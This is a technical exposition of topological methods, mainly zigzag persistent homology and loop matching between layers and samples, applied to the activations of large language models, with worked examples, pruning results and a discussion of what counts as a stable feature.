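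The reordered week from the first section shows the advantage of zigzag persistence over separate barcodes. When each point is connected to two neighbours, the intersection is seven isolated points, so the first loop ends and a different one begins.

A point's nearest neighbours depend only on the order of its distances to the other points. Multiplying every activation at a layer by the same positive number, rotating the cloud or shifting it preserves that order, so the complex stays the same. Growing activations therefore don't cause the problem they caused for Euclidean barcodes. In slides from 2025, Gardinazzi and colleagues give a related reason for using nearest neighbours: each layer transforms the cloud nonlinearly, so no single radius for joining points is an obvious choice at every depth. A layer that stretches the cloud along only some directions can still change which prompts are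 neighbours.

A fixed $k$ causes its own problem when many prompts share one value of a concept. Suppose a cloud contains ten prompts for each day of the week, and the prompts for each day sit close together. With $k = 4$, the nearest neighbours of every prompt all mention the same day as that prompt. The complex therefore splits into at least seven pieces, and no ring joins them even if the model has arranged the days in a circle. Edges between days appear only once $k$ reaches 10.

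### Three small cases

The example below uses five prompts, $a, b, c, d, e$, to show when a loop survives. Its complexes are simplified and aren't built from a fixed number of neighbours, but the rule for intersections is the same.

In the first case, both layers contain the square with edges $ab, bc, cd, da$ and neither contains a diagonal. Prompt $e$ is joined to $a$ in layer 0 and to $c$ in layer 1, so the intersection contains the square and $e$ as an isolated point. The same cycle surrounds a hole at all three positions, which gives one bar in dimension 1, covering positions 0 to 2. In dimension 0, $e$ adds a short bar at position 1 only, because its neighbor changes between the layers. Neither layer has a second component.

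The second case has three layers. The square appears in all of them, but in layer 1 the prompts $a$ and $c$ are close enough to be neighbours. The chord $ac$ completes two triangles, $abc$ and $acd$, which fill the square.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | layer 0 | intersection | layer 1 | intersection | layer 2 |
| $\beta_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

There are two bars, one covering positions 0 and 1 and the other covering positions 3 and 4. No bar can pass through position 2, because layer 1 has no loop. The square in layer 2 has the same prompts and edges as the square in layer 0, but it counts as a new loop because zigzag persistence never reconnects a loop after an interruption, even one of a single layer.

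In the third case, a detour through $e$ replaces the edge $ab$. Layer 0 contains the square, and layer 1 contains the pentagon $a, e, b, c, d$, without the edge $ab$. The outcome depends on where $e$ was in layer 0. If $e$ was already a neighbour of both $a$ and $b$, the three edges $ab$, $ae$ and $be$ were all present and the triangle $abe$ was filled. The intersection then contains the whole pentagon. In layer 0 the pentagon and the square differ by the boundary of $abe$,

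$$(ae + eb + bc + cd + da) + (ab + bc + cd + da) = ab + ae + eb,$$

so they go round the same hole, and one bar covers both layers. If $e$ was elsewhere in layer 0, the intersection contains only the path $b, c, d, a$, which encloses nothing. The square ends at layer 0 and the pentagon starts at layer 1 as a separate loop.

A loop therefore survives if at least one cycle round it has all its edges in both layers. Large loops with few alternative routes are easily lost. If each edge independently has a 90% chance of surviving to the next layer, a given cycle of 4 edges has a 66% chance of surviving intact, one of 7 edges 48%, and one of 30 edges 4%. A thick ring, with many prompts across its width, is more likely to survive because many different cycles go round it.

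### Why the bars exist and are unique

In larger examples, dozens of loops may overlap, merge or share edges, and it isn't obvious that they can be sorted into separate bars. The proof that they can uses linear algebra. Homology gives a vector space at every position, and each inclusion gives a linear map from an intersection to a neighbouring layer. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) calls this a representation of a quiver of type $A_n$, which is a row of $n$ vector spaces with one linear map between each neighbouring pair, which can point in either direction.

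The simplest such row is an interval, which has a one-dimensional space at each position from $b$ to $d$, identity maps between these spaces, and zero everywhere else. Gabriel's 1972 theorem implies that every row of finite-dimensional spaces is a direct sum of intervals, whichever way the maps point.

This is because each space has neighbours on only two sides. Tracing vectors to the left sorts them by how far back they go, which gives a chain of nested subspaces. Tracing them to the right gives a second chain. Two such chains always have a common basis, meaning a single basis of the space that contains a basis for every subspace in both chains. Each vector in this common basis then has a definite first and last position. Three chains may have no common basis. For example, three different lines through the origin of a plane have none, because each line would need its own basis vector and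 a basis of the plane has only two.

Gardinazzi and colleagues fix $k$ and follow only the layers because, if scale and depth both vary, each complex has neighbours in four directions and a list of bars generally no longer exists. They cite work by Kim and Mémoli that varies both, but its main summary needs six indices per entry, four for time and two for scale. With $k$ fixed, the bars measure persistence in depth at a single scale and contain no information about persistence in scale.

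For uniqueness, let $r(i,j)$ be the number of bars that cover every position from $i$ to $j$. This number can be computed from the linear maps without choosing a basis, so it is the same for every way of splitting the row. The number of bars that start exactly at $b$ and end exactly at $d$ follows by inclusion and exclusion:

$$N(b,d) = r(b,d) - r(b-1,d) - r(b,d+1) + r(b-1,d+1).$$

The list of bars is unique, but it doesn't determine which loop each bar represents. Suppose loops $x$ and $y$ appear at the same layer and only $x$ survives to the next. The short bar could represent either $y$ or the sum $x + y$, and both choices are equally valid. Identifying the prompts a bar is "about" therefore requires a further choice.

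### Intersections or unions

One could also use the simplices that occur in at least one of the two layers, instead of only those that both share. The maps then go from each layer into this union. Gardinazzi and colleagues use intersections and note that unions carry equivalent information.

In the first case above, the union of the layers contains the square and both edges at $e$, which makes six edges on five points and two independent loops. One is the square, whose bar again covers all three positions. The other passes through $a$, $e$ and $c$ and exists only in the union. The version with intersections had an extra component at position 1 instead of this loop. By a theorem called the diamond principle, a hole of dimension $p+1$ that exists only in the union always corresponds to a hole of dimension $p$ that exists only in the intersection. All other bars cover the same layers in both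 versions.

The equivalence requires taking the union of the two complexes themselves. Merging the two neighbour graphs first and then filling the cliques can create new triangles whose edges come partly from one layer and partly from the other. Intersections do not have this problem, because filling the cliques of the shared edges gives exactly the shared simplices.

Another option is for the complex at each step to contain every simplex seen so far. The complexes are then nested, so ordinary persistent homology applies, but they keep edges between prompts that have since separated. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* makes the corresponding point about training, where a zigzag can still represent what the current model can do.

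### Cost

The neighbour graph keeps the complexes small. A full Vietoris-Rips complex on 500 prompts has 20.7 million triangles at its largest scale, whereas a graph with four neighbours per prompt has at most 2,000 edges and a few thousand triangles. Even if every edge were replaced at each of the 31 transitions in a 32-layer model, there would be only about 124,000 edge removals and additions, plus those of the simplices containing these edges.

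The standard method for computing a zigzag barcode reduces a matrix, and its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the total number of simplices added and removed. In practice, most matrices are sparse and much faster to reduce. Gardinazzi and colleagues credit recent algorithms, in particular one that Dey and Hou published in 2022, with making such calculations feasible at scale. Dey and Hou's algorithm converts the zigzag into an ordinary filtration of the same length, built from copies of the simplices, and derives the zigzag bars from the ordinary ones. Fast software for ordinary persistence can therefore handle most of the computation.

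### From bars to two curves

The intersections are part of the construction rather than the model, so Gardinazzi and colleagues remove them before counting by moving any birth or death at an intersection forward to the next layer. In layer numbers, the second case above then has the bars $[0,1)$ and $[2,3)$. The second number in each bar is the first layer at which the loop is gone, or one past the last layer if it never closes. A hole that exists only in an intersection gets the same birth and death, so it is dropped. Let $n(b,d)$ be the number of loops with birth $b$ and death $d$ after this step. They plot these counts as a grid, which they call the effective persistence image.

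They reduce the grid to two curves. The births' relative frequency describes where in the model new holes appear. A weight $|\ell - \ell'|^\alpha$, where $\ell$ is the birth layer and $\ell'$ the death layer, emphasises long-lived holes when $\alpha$ is positive and short-lived ones when it is negative. The formula as published cannot be quite right, however. It divides by the number of holes born at the same layer, so at $\alpha = 0$ it gives the same value at every layer whatever the data. A version that fits their description, and varies with depth, divides by the births at all layers:

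$$B(\ell) = \frac{\sum_{d} (d-\ell)^\alpha \, n(\ell,d)}{\sum_{b,d} (d-b)^\alpha \, n(b,d)}.$$

The other curve, inter-layer persistence, starts from a comparison of two layers $\ell$ and $m$:

$$Z(\ell,m) = \frac{\text{loops open at } \ell, \text{ at } m \text{ and at every layer between}}{\text{loops open at } \ell}.$$

The published formula for $Z$ uses the same symbols for the two layers and for the births and deaths it sums over, which makes it ambiguous. The definition in words, which Gardinazzi and colleagues repeat in their slides, settles the meaning. A loop counts if its birth is no later than the earlier layer and its death comes after the later one. They then average over all other layers, earlier and later, with the same kind of weight:

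$$\bar Z(\ell) = \frac{\sum_{m \ne \ell} |\ell-m|^\alpha \, Z(\ell,m)}{\sum_{m \ne \ell} |\ell-m|^\alpha}.$$

For example, a model with layers numbered 1 to 5 might have six loops. Loops $A$ and $B$ each have the bar $[1,2)$, $C$ has $[2,3)$, $D$ has $[2,5)$, $E$ has $[3,6)$ and $F$ has $[5,6)$.

| Layer | Open loops | $B$, $\alpha=0$ | $B$, $\alpha=2$ | $\bar Z$, $\alpha=0$ | $\bar Z$, $\alpha=2$ |
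|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $A, B$ | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $C, D$ | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 3 | $D, E$ | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 4 | $D, E$ | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 5 | $E, F$ | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

For example, both loops open at layer 3 are still present at layer 4, so $Z(3,4) = 1$. Only $E$ reaches layer 5 and only $D$ was present at layer 2, so $Z(3,5) = Z(3,2) = 0.5$. Neither was present at layer 1, so $Z(3,1) = 0$. The plain average of the four values is 0.50. With $\alpha = 2$, comparisons two layers away count four times as much as those one layer away, and the average is 0.35. The Betti number is 2 at every layer, so counting loops layer by layer would miss these changes.

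With a large $\alpha$, the second curve also peaks in the middle even when no part of the model is more stable than any other. This is because no layer is very far from a middle layer, whereas the heavily weighted comparisons from the first layer reach across the whole model. Suppose that, at every depth of a 32-layer model, half the open loops survive to the next layer and half were already open at the previous one. The value of $\bar Z$ at layer 16 is then 7.6 times that at layer 1 with $\alpha = 2$, but only 1.2 times with $\alpha = -1$.

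### Four phases in four models

Gardinazzi and colleagues studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B, all with 32 layers. Their prompts came from four collections, containing film review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), mixed text from the Pile, mathematical problems, and computer code. They took 8,000 prompts from each collection and split them into 16 subsets of 500. Their reported curves are averages over the subsets.

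They tried every $k$ from 1 to 15 and chose 4 because it gave the largest total number of holes. This rule is convenient for statistics, but it counts accidental holes the same as meaningful ones. Loops far outnumbered holes of other dimensions, so the main results cover only loops.

They report tens of thousands of loops per layer. That count would fit all 16 subsets together or a single cloud of 8,000 prompts, but not one subset, because 500 prompts with at most 2,000 edges can form only about 1,500 independent loops. Either way, there may be up to three loops per prompt, and many of them are probably small. The smallest possible loop is four prompts connected in a square with neither diagonal present.

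They distinguished four phases from the two curves. As a check, they removed five adjacent layers at a time, shifting the block by two layers each time, and measured accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of whether a model can tell which of two nouns a sentence refers to.

| Part of the model | What happens to loops | Accuracy after removing layers there |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | many births, mostly of short-lived loops | close to guessing |
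| Middle layers | births of long-lived loops peak | rises almost to its maximum |
| Middle to late layers | few new short-lived loops, older ones remain | stays high |
| Last two or three layers | births jump and persistence drops | drops again |

They interpret this as the prompts rearranging rapidly at first, settling into relative positions, adjusting slightly, and finally undergoing another large rearrangement as the model prepares its output. The pattern appeared in all four models and across the other prompt collections and benchmarks.

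The built-in peak weakens the evidence from the middle layers, where long-lived loops would show high inter-layer persistence to some extent even with uniform turnover. The births of these loops are better evidence, because loops born early have the most layers left to survive in, yet the observed peak in births comes later. The short-lived curve is also hard to explain as an artefact. The weighting would produce a symmetrical shape, but the curve climbs until the second half of the model, levels off and then falls suddenly.

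Gardinazzi and colleagues also noticed that models with a higher peak of long-lived loops performed worse. Pythia had the highest peak and Mistral the lowest. This could easily be a coincidence, since there were only four models and they differ in training data and much else.

The curves vary little across the 16 subsets, so they are stable under resampling. This doesn't show that any individual loop is stable, because the subsets share no prompts. A loop from one subset cannot reappear in another, so only the rates of birth and death can be compared. The curves are also similar for film reviews and computer code, which suggests that they depend more on how these models process text in general than on the subject of the prompts.

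The reported number of phases has since changed. *Zigzag Persistence of Large Language Models Representations* (Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to Llama-3.1, OSS-20B and Phi-4, using the film reviews, and describes three phases: rapid early changes, a stable middle and a final reorganisation. The earlier second and third phases may have been combined into one, since the algorithm returns bars, not phases, and a researcher has to decide where each phase begins and ends. The newer models still show a contrast between a stable middle and unstable ends.

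### Shuffled text

If long-lived loops reflected the meaning of the prompts, there should be fewer of them when that meaning is destroyed. When Gardinazzi and colleagues repeated the analysis with shuffled prompts, births of long-lived loops still peaked in the middle layers, and the peak was higher than for ordinary text.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model forms stable concepts in its middle layers. A shuffled film review still contains words about films, though, so the model could group shuffled prompts by vocabulary. The middle layers may also do less to text they can't parse, so that prompts keep whatever neighbours they had. Under either explanation, long-lived loops would be compatible with concepts but would not be a sign of sentence meaning.

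The curve shows relative frequencies, so the higher peak doesn't necessarily mean more long-lived loops. In the five-layer example, removing loop $E$ would raise layer 2's share at $\alpha = 2$ from 0.45 to 0.77 without adding any loops there. Finding out whether shuffled text has more long-lived loops would require comparing the raw counts in the effective persistence images.

As described in the previous section, Fitz and colleagues found that LSTMs trained on random sentences did not develop the holes that appeared with real language. Those networks never learned a language, whereas Gardinazzi and colleagues gave shuffled text to models that had. The two results are compatible if training on real language creates the tendency to form holes and the trained model then forms them on almost any input.

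### Removing the stable layers

The third phase suggested a way to prune layers. If prompts barely rearrange between two layers, the model might work without the layers in between. Gardinazzi and colleagues removed the layers whose inter-layer persistence, weighted towards short-lived loops, was within 10% of its maximum. They used the Pile to identify these layers and tested the shortened models on three benchmarks.

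For comparison, they used two published methods that measure how similar a layer's output is to its input, one using the angle between activations and the other a score called Block Influence. They set the number of layers to remove, and both methods selected the same layers. Each cell below gives three accuracies in per cent, in this order: the full model, after zigzag pruning, and after similarity pruning.

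| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.7 / 37.4 / 44.0 | 58.5 / 44.7 / 42.8 | 74.4 / 68.7 / 67.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.1 / 53.4 / 53.4 | 61.4 / 41.6 / 41.6 | 77.1 / 70.0 / 70.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4 / 53.2 / 38.2 | 62.8 / 36.7 / 34.5 | 77.4 / 66.5 / 63.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | not tested | 49.7 / 31.4 / 35.0 | 63.3 / 55.7 / 58.1 |

Zigzag pruning did better in five of the eleven comparisons, worse in three, and tied on all three benchmarks for Llama 3. MMLU uses exam questions with four options, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible of four continuations, so guessing scores 25% on both. Zigzag pruning cut Mistral's margin over guessing on HellaSwag by about two thirds. The stable layers are thus less important than the early ones but still contribute substantially to performance.

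The largest difference is 15 percentage points, for Mistral on MMLU. The methods removed nearly the same layers, so this difference depends on exactly where the removed block begins and ends. Gardinazzi and colleagues found that MMLU scores fell sharply when they removed the last two or three layers of the third phase. A method that happens to spare those layers will do much better on MMLU, regardless of what the method measures.

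The overlap also makes it doubtful that the loops add any information. If every activation points in almost the same direction before and after a layer, most prompts keep their neighbours, and their loops survive. The angle between each activation before and after the layer detects this without any complexes. The share of neighbour edges that two layers have in common would be a closer comparison, and the intersections already contain those edges. Topology would be useful if loops predicted something that this share did not, such as the effect of removing a layer that preserves most edges but destroys many loops.

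In the 2026 follow-up, Gardinazzi and colleagues report that removing a contiguous block of layers where persistence was high preserved performance on MMLU, although OSS-20B was more sensitive to pruning than the other models. *Topology-Aware Layer Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images and video. It builds each cloud from the tokens of one input, so the loops describe how those tokens are arranged. It also gives long-lived holes extra weight.

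### Loops without names

The complexes record which prompts they contain, and the zigzag uses this information to determine which loops survive. But the effective persistence image keeps only the birth and death of each loop, and the two curves keep even less. A loop of reviews that praise different aspects of a film would therefore add exactly as much to the curves as a loop of four unrelated sentences, if both lasted equally long.

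A concept could also have a clear loop without visibly affecting the result. Suppose one of 1,000 loops represents the days of the week and persists through all 32 layers. It adds at most 0.1 percentage points to inter-layer persistence at any layer, so the phases could look the same with or without it. The middle phase could also be strong even if a person could not label any of the loops.

*HalluZig* (2026) goes further in interpreting unnamed loops. It applies zigzag persistence to attention graphs to detect hallucinations, answers that a model makes up. The points in these graphs are the tokens of a text, and the edges show which tokens draw information from which others. The paper proposes that loops in factual statements tend to last over several layers and represent "the successful consolidation of a concept". A classifier trained on the bars could detect hallucinations even if this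 hypothesis were false, since false statements might just produce less stable attention. Testing the hypothesis would require finding the tokens in each long-lived loop and checking whether they belong to one concept.

Even a single long bar can be misleading, because a hole may outlast the prompts around it. Gardinazzi and colleagues note that a hole need not keep the same simplices throughout its life. They consider this an advantage because a small change in the neighbour graph then doesn't end the bar. But repeated small changes can add up. Suppose a new prompt $b'$ becomes a neighbour of $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the square $abcd$. The triangles $abb'$ and $bb'c$ fill in, so the cycle $a, b', c, d$ goes round the same hole as the original square. At the next layer $b$ moves away, and the loop continues through $b'$. If new prompts replace $c$, $d$ and $a$ in the same way, a single bar begins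 with a loop of four prompts and ends with a loop of four others. In principle, a ring of days could turn into a ring of colours this way, if there were a prompt at each step close enough to bridge the two.

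## Matching individual loops between layers and samples

A zigzag bar gives the layers at which a hole exists. To follow the loop of weekdays, a researcher also has to know which bar belongs to the weekdays, and whether the loop at layer 20 is the same as the one at layer 10. The prompts on a cycle printed for each layer can change while the hole stays the same, so comparing them doesn't reliably show whether two loops match.

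### One hole, many cycles

In the idealised week, scales between 1.564 and 1.950 join days that are one or two steps apart. The shortest routes around the hole then contain four days, for example Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday. This route differs from the full ring by the boundaries of three filled triangles, so it is a representative cycle of the same hole. Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday is another. If the software prints one of these at layer 10 and the other at layer 11, the two lists share only Sunday, even if no distance has changed.

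A fixed rule makes the choice of cycle repeatable. *Fast Topological Signal Identification and Persistent Cohomological Cycle Matching* (García-Redondo, Monod and Song, 2022) describes one that takes a cycle from the calculation when a triangle closes the hole. However, small changes in distance can change the order in which triangles appear, and the rule may then select a different cycle.

As with zigzag bars, it can be unclear which hole a bar represents. If a loop of days has the bar $[1, 3)$ and a loop of colours has the bar $[1, 2)$, the longer bar could represent either the days loop alone or, until scale 2, the sum of the two loops. Yoon, Ghrist and Giusti (2022) prove in *Persistent Extensions and Analogous Bars* that a loop can be added in this way only if it appears no later and closes no later than the original. If no two loops close at the same scale, every loop that could be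 added has closed by the last scale before the bar ends. The hole at that scale is therefore unambiguous modulo 2, and Yoon and colleagues use it to represent the bar.

### Matching through a shared space

Reani and Bobrowski (2021), in *Cycle Registration in Persistent Homology with Applications in Topological Bootstrap*, match loops in two clouds by placing both clouds in the same space. A loop from one cloud matches a loop from the other if they go round the same hole in the combined cloud, like the two rims of an open cylinder. This is simple at a single scale, but the two loops may appear and close at different scales. Their method for whole barcodes, cycle registration, has four steps:

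1. Compute the loop barcode of each cloud.
2. Build a filtration on the union of the clouds, adding one simplex at a time.
3. Compute an "image bar" for each loop that survives in the union. It starts when the loop appears in its own cloud and ends when the loop closes in the union, which can happen earlier because the other cloud provides extra triangles.
4. Match two loops if the same triangle ends both image bars.

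Adding one simplex at a time matters because a single triangle can close at most one hole. The week example breaks this condition because seven edges appear together at scale 0.868. García-Redondo and colleagues extend the method to such ties by fixing an order for simplices that appear at the same scale.

The output is a list of pairs in which each loop has at most one partner. This can be misleading when a loop in one cloud corresponds to the sum of two loops in the other. Reani and Bobrowski give an example in which the rule pairs such a loop with only one of the two.

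Differences in scale or sampling can also prevent a match. Yoon and colleagues drew three samples from a ring-shaped region, one concentrated near the inner edge and two from the same distribution around the middle. The method matched the inner sample with one of the middle samples, but could not match the two middle samples with each other because the loop in one appeared at too large a scale.

Unlike zigzag persistence, cycle registration can compare non-adjacent layers. In an earlier example, a square of prompts was open at layers 0 and 2 but filled at layer 1, so the zigzag counted two separate loops. Matching layer 0 directly with layer 2 could identify them as the same loop.

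García-Redondo and colleagues sped up the calculation by using cohomology, a dual form of homology that gives the same bars but lets the software skip much of the matrix reduction. They used it to follow 32 cell outlines through 15 slices of a microscope image, and the two chambers of a zebrafish heart through ten video frames. Matching two sets of 500 random points in a square took a median of 8 minutes, and two sets of 1,000 took 92 minutes. At 8 minutes per pair, matching the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers in a 32-layer model would take about four hours for 500 prompts, or less if the comparisons run in parallel.

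### Affinity and prevalence

A match can be weak, so Reani and Bobrowski give each one a score between 0 and 1, which they call its affinity. It uses the Jaccard index of two intervals, the length of their overlap divided by the length they cover together:

$$J(I, I') = \frac{|I \cap I'|}{|I \cup I'|}.$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the matched bars and $\tilde\alpha$ and $\tilde\beta$ their image bars, the affinity is

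$$\rho(\alpha,\beta) = J(\alpha,\beta)\, J(\alpha,\tilde\alpha)\, J(\beta,\tilde\beta).$$

The first factor is high when the loops exist at similar scales. The other two are high when each loop lasts nearly as long in the union as in its own cloud, which usually means the loops enclose much of the same region.

For example, suppose $\alpha = [1, 3)$ and $\beta = [1.2, 3.2)$, and both loops close at 2.8 in the union. The three factors are $1.8/2.2$, $1.8/2$ and $1.6/2$, which gives an affinity of 0.59.

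Prevalence measures how consistently a loop reappears when the cloud is replaced by another sample. The researcher draws $K$ new samples, matches the original loop $\alpha$ with a loop $\beta_k$ in each, and averages the affinities:

$$\operatorname{prev}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho(\alpha,\beta_k),$$

with $\rho = 0$ for any sample that has no match.

| Loop | Affinities in five samples | Share matched | Prevalence |
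|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of weekdays | 0.59, 0.70, 0, 0.65, 0.66 | 80% | 0.52 |
| Accidental loop | 0.15, 0.20, 0.10, 0.25, 0.20 | 100% | 0.18 |

In this invented example, counting matches would favour the accidental loop. Reani and Bobrowski found the same problem in real calculations. They had planned to use the frequency of matches alone, but with 1,000 random points in a square, large accidental loops were repeatedly matched to loops in new samples. The matched loops were inconsistent in shape and position, which the affinity penalises.

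Prevalence can reveal a loop that bar length would miss. In a simulation with 500 points, Reani and Bobrowski hid a small ring of five clusters among random points. The ring's bar was no longer than many accidental ones, but it had the highest prevalence whether the random points made up 30% or 70% of the cloud. Its prevalence was much lower at 70%.

García-Redondo and colleagues also tried other versions of the affinity. One leaves out the comparisons between each bar and its image bar and multiplies $J(\alpha,\beta)$ by $J(\tilde\alpha,\tilde\beta)$. This version stays high when a loop moves, which could be useful for layers that drift, but it gave some accidental loops a prevalence of 0.6 to 0.7.

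### Carrying a cycle through a zigzag

In *Adaptive tracking of representative cycles in regular and zigzag persistent homology*, Gamble, Chintakunta and Krim (2014) present a method that takes a sequence of complexes and returns the usual zigzag bars, together with a particular cycle for each bar at every step. They developed it to follow gaps in the coverage of moving sensors.

Gamble and colleagues break each change between complexes into single additions and removals. If removing a triangle opens a hole, the triangle had filled that hole, so its three edges are a natural choice of cycle. If adding an edge creates a loop, there may be no natural choice. Suppose that the twelve months form a ring and a new edge joins January to July. The edge splits the hole in two, one bordered by the months from January to July and the other by the months from July to January. The zigzag records one more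 bar, but either half could be the new hole. Their method uses the natural choice when there is one and carries it forward as far as possible, while keeping the cycles consistent with the bars.

The method would fit the neighbour graphs that Gardinazzi and colleagues built for language models, because those already form a zigzag. It would show which prompts form the loop behind a long bar at each layer, and so whether a loop of days had gradually become a loop of colours. But many edges can change at once between two layers, so the researcher has to choose an order in which to process them, and a different order could give different cycles for the same bars. Running the method with several orders would show which cycles depend on this choice.

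### Matching without a shared space

Unlike separate samples, the layers of a transformer all represent the same prompts. Yoon and colleagues developed a method called persistent extension for this situation. It requires the distances between prompts within each layer, but no distances between layers.

To follow a loop from layer 10 to layer 11, the method takes the complex of layer 10 at the last scale before the loop's hole closes and intersects it with the complex of layer 11 at every scale. It then looks for cycles in the intersection that go round that hole in layer 10, and finds which holes they go round in layer 11. This resembles the intersections in a zigzag, but it compares the first layer with every distance scale of the second instead of using a fixed number of neighbours.

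For example, in the reordered week, layer 11 places days two steps apart in the calendar next to each other. Just before the hole in layer 10 closes, that layer has edges between days one or two steps apart. At scale 0.868, the ring in layer 11 consists of the two-step edges, so the intersection contains it. But in layer 10 this ring goes round the hole twice, which counts as zero modulo 2. The calendar ring enters the intersection only at 1.950, when the hole in layer 11 has already closed. The method therefore correctly finds no match.

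The output is often many candidates rather than a single match. In an example on a torus, 14 short-lived loops were open in the intersection when the chosen loop first appeared there. Adding any combination of them to the chosen loop gives another valid version of it, so there were $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ versions at that scale alone. Yoon and colleagues therefore report a baseline match and a list of loops that can be added to it.

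Persistent extension cannot match two clouds with different points, such as the activations of two models tested on different prompts. For these, Yoon and colleagues propose the method of analogous bars. It requires the distances within each cloud, $P$ and $Q$, and the distances between points of $P$ and points of $Q$. The distances between the clouds don't have to come from a common space.

The third table defines a "witness complex" on $P$. Its vertices are the points of $P$, and a set of them forms a simplex at scale $\varepsilon$ if some point of $Q$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of them all. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives the witness complex on $Q$, and Dowker's theorem provides an explicit way to translate holes in one complex into holes in the other. To match a loop in $Q$, the method extends it to the witness complex on $Q$, translates it to the witness complex on $P$, and extends it again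 to the ordinary complex of $P$.

The extensions at both ends are needed because a witness complex can have a loop that neither cloud has. If $P$ covers one half of a circle and $Q$ the other, the witness complex has a loop even though each cloud is only an arc. The result is again a set of possible matches, and Yoon and colleagues leave open how to measure confidence in any one of them.

### How far a loop can move between layers

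None of these four papers tests its method on the layers of a language model, so we have to infer from the definitions how the methods would behave there. Cycle registration is possible because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so all layers share the same coordinates. But activations tend to grow with depth and their directions can change, so two layers may lie far apart in the shared space even if the prompts keep the same arrangement.

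In the calculations below, layer 10 has the idealised week on a circle of radius 1, and layer 11 has the same week with one change.

| Change at layer 11 | Affinity in cycle registration | Persistent extension |
|---|---|---|
| moves by 1 at right angles to the circle's plane | 1.00 | match |
| moves by more than 1.75 in that direction | no match | match |
| rotates half a step within its plane | 0.75 | match |
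| turns into two entirely new directions | at most 0.26 | match |
| doubles in size around the same centre | 0.007 | match |
| grows more than 2.25 times | no match | match |
| days take the Monday, Wednesday, Friday order | 1.00 | no match |

When the ring moves a distance $h$ at right angles to its plane, the two rings are the rims of a cylinder whose wall fills in at scale $\sqrt{0.868^2 + h^2}$. For the loops to match, the wall has to fill in before the rings close at 1.950, so $h$ must be less than about 1.75. Moving the ring within its plane has a larger effect. García-Redondo and colleagues found that the affinity of two circles of radius 1 fell steadily as their centres moved apart, and that the match disappeared at a distance of about 1.

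A layer that adds the same vector to every prompt moves the whole cloud without changing its shape. Subtracting each layer's mean activation removes this shift, and dividing by the cloud's size removes uniform growth. Rotations are harder to correct. Reani and Bobrowski suggest searching for the best match over all rotations and shifts when comparing barcodes. Between layers, this search would match a ring that had rotated into new directions, but the match would no longer be evidence that the model kept the ring in the same part of the residual stream.

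In the last row of the table, cycle registration matches the two rings perfectly even though the days have changed places, because it compares positions and ignores which prompt is at each one. Persistent extension is better for following a named loop across layers, because it uses the identities of the prompts and is unaffected by shifts, rotations and uniform growth. Cycle registration could then show whether the loop also stays in the same place. Neither method can recover a loop that noise has removed from a layer's barcode.

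Within a layer, prevalence would help show whether a loop depends on the particular prompts, but the usual resampling method works badly for a concept with few members. Seven draws with replacement from seven weekday prompts include all seven days only 0.6% of the time, and losing even one day greatly shortens the week's bar. Reani and Bobrowski also add a little random noise to each resampled point, with a variance of 0.001 per coordinate in their torus simulations. In 4,096 dimensions, the same variance would add about 8.2 to the squared distance between two resampled points, while the squared distance between neighbouring days is only 0.75. A researcher can avoid both problems by writing many sentences for each day and drawing one per day for every sample, so that each cloud contains the whole week and the variation comes from the wording.

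## What counts as a stable feature

A ring of weekdays that reappears in each of these samples is stable only for the sentences the researcher wrote. It might not appear with new sentences, in another layer or in another model. Calling a loop "stable" can mean that it remains under any of at least six different changes, and each needs its own test.

| Change | What a stable loop does | Test |
|---|---|---|
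| Scale | stays open as the distance threshold rises | length of the bar, or its ratio of death to birth |
| Noise | survives small movements of the points | the stability theorem, or adding noise and recomputing |
| Resampling | reappears with new prompts of the same kind | prevalence, confidence sets |
| Layer | stays open through successive layers | zigzag persistence, persistent extension |
| Context | reappears when the wording changes | new templates, paraphrases |
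| Model | reappears in other networks | other random seeds and architectures |

A loop can pass one of these tests and fail another. In Reani and Bobrowski's example of a small dense circle and three stray points, the stray points create the loop with the longest bar. This loop also withstands small movements of the points, because only a large movement can remove a long bar. But a resample drawn with replacement includes a given point only about 63% of the time, and all three stray points about 25% of the time, so most resamples lack the loop. Their hidden ring of five clusters, by contrast, had an unremarkable bar but high prevalence.

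The reordered week is stable in scale at each layer but not across layers. A loop can also depend on the prompt template. It may appear in every new sample of prompts of the form "Meet me on Monday" but not in prompts about shop opening hours.

### How far the points can move

For noise there is a mathematical guarantee. If every activation moves by at most $\delta$, the distance between any two of them changes by at most $2\delta$. A simplex that was present at scale $\varepsilon$ before the movement is therefore present at scale $\varepsilon + 2\delta$ afterwards, and the same holds in reverse. Chazal, de Silva and Oudot (2012), in *Persistence stability for geometric complexes*, prove a general theorem that covers this case. For the Vietoris-Rips barcodes $D(X)$ and $D(Y)$ of two clouds,

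$$d_B(D(X), D(Y)) \le 2\, d_{GH}(X,Y).$$

Here $d_B$ is the bottleneck distance and $d_{GH}$ is the Gromov-Hausdorff distance. A pairing of the two clouds gives every point at least one partner, and its distortion is the largest difference between a distance in $X$ and the corresponding distance in $Y$. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance is half the smallest distortion of any pairing. Pairing each prompt's point in $X$ with its point in $Y$ gives a distortion of at most $2\delta$, so $d_{GH} \le \delta$ and the ends of the bars move by at most $2\delta$.

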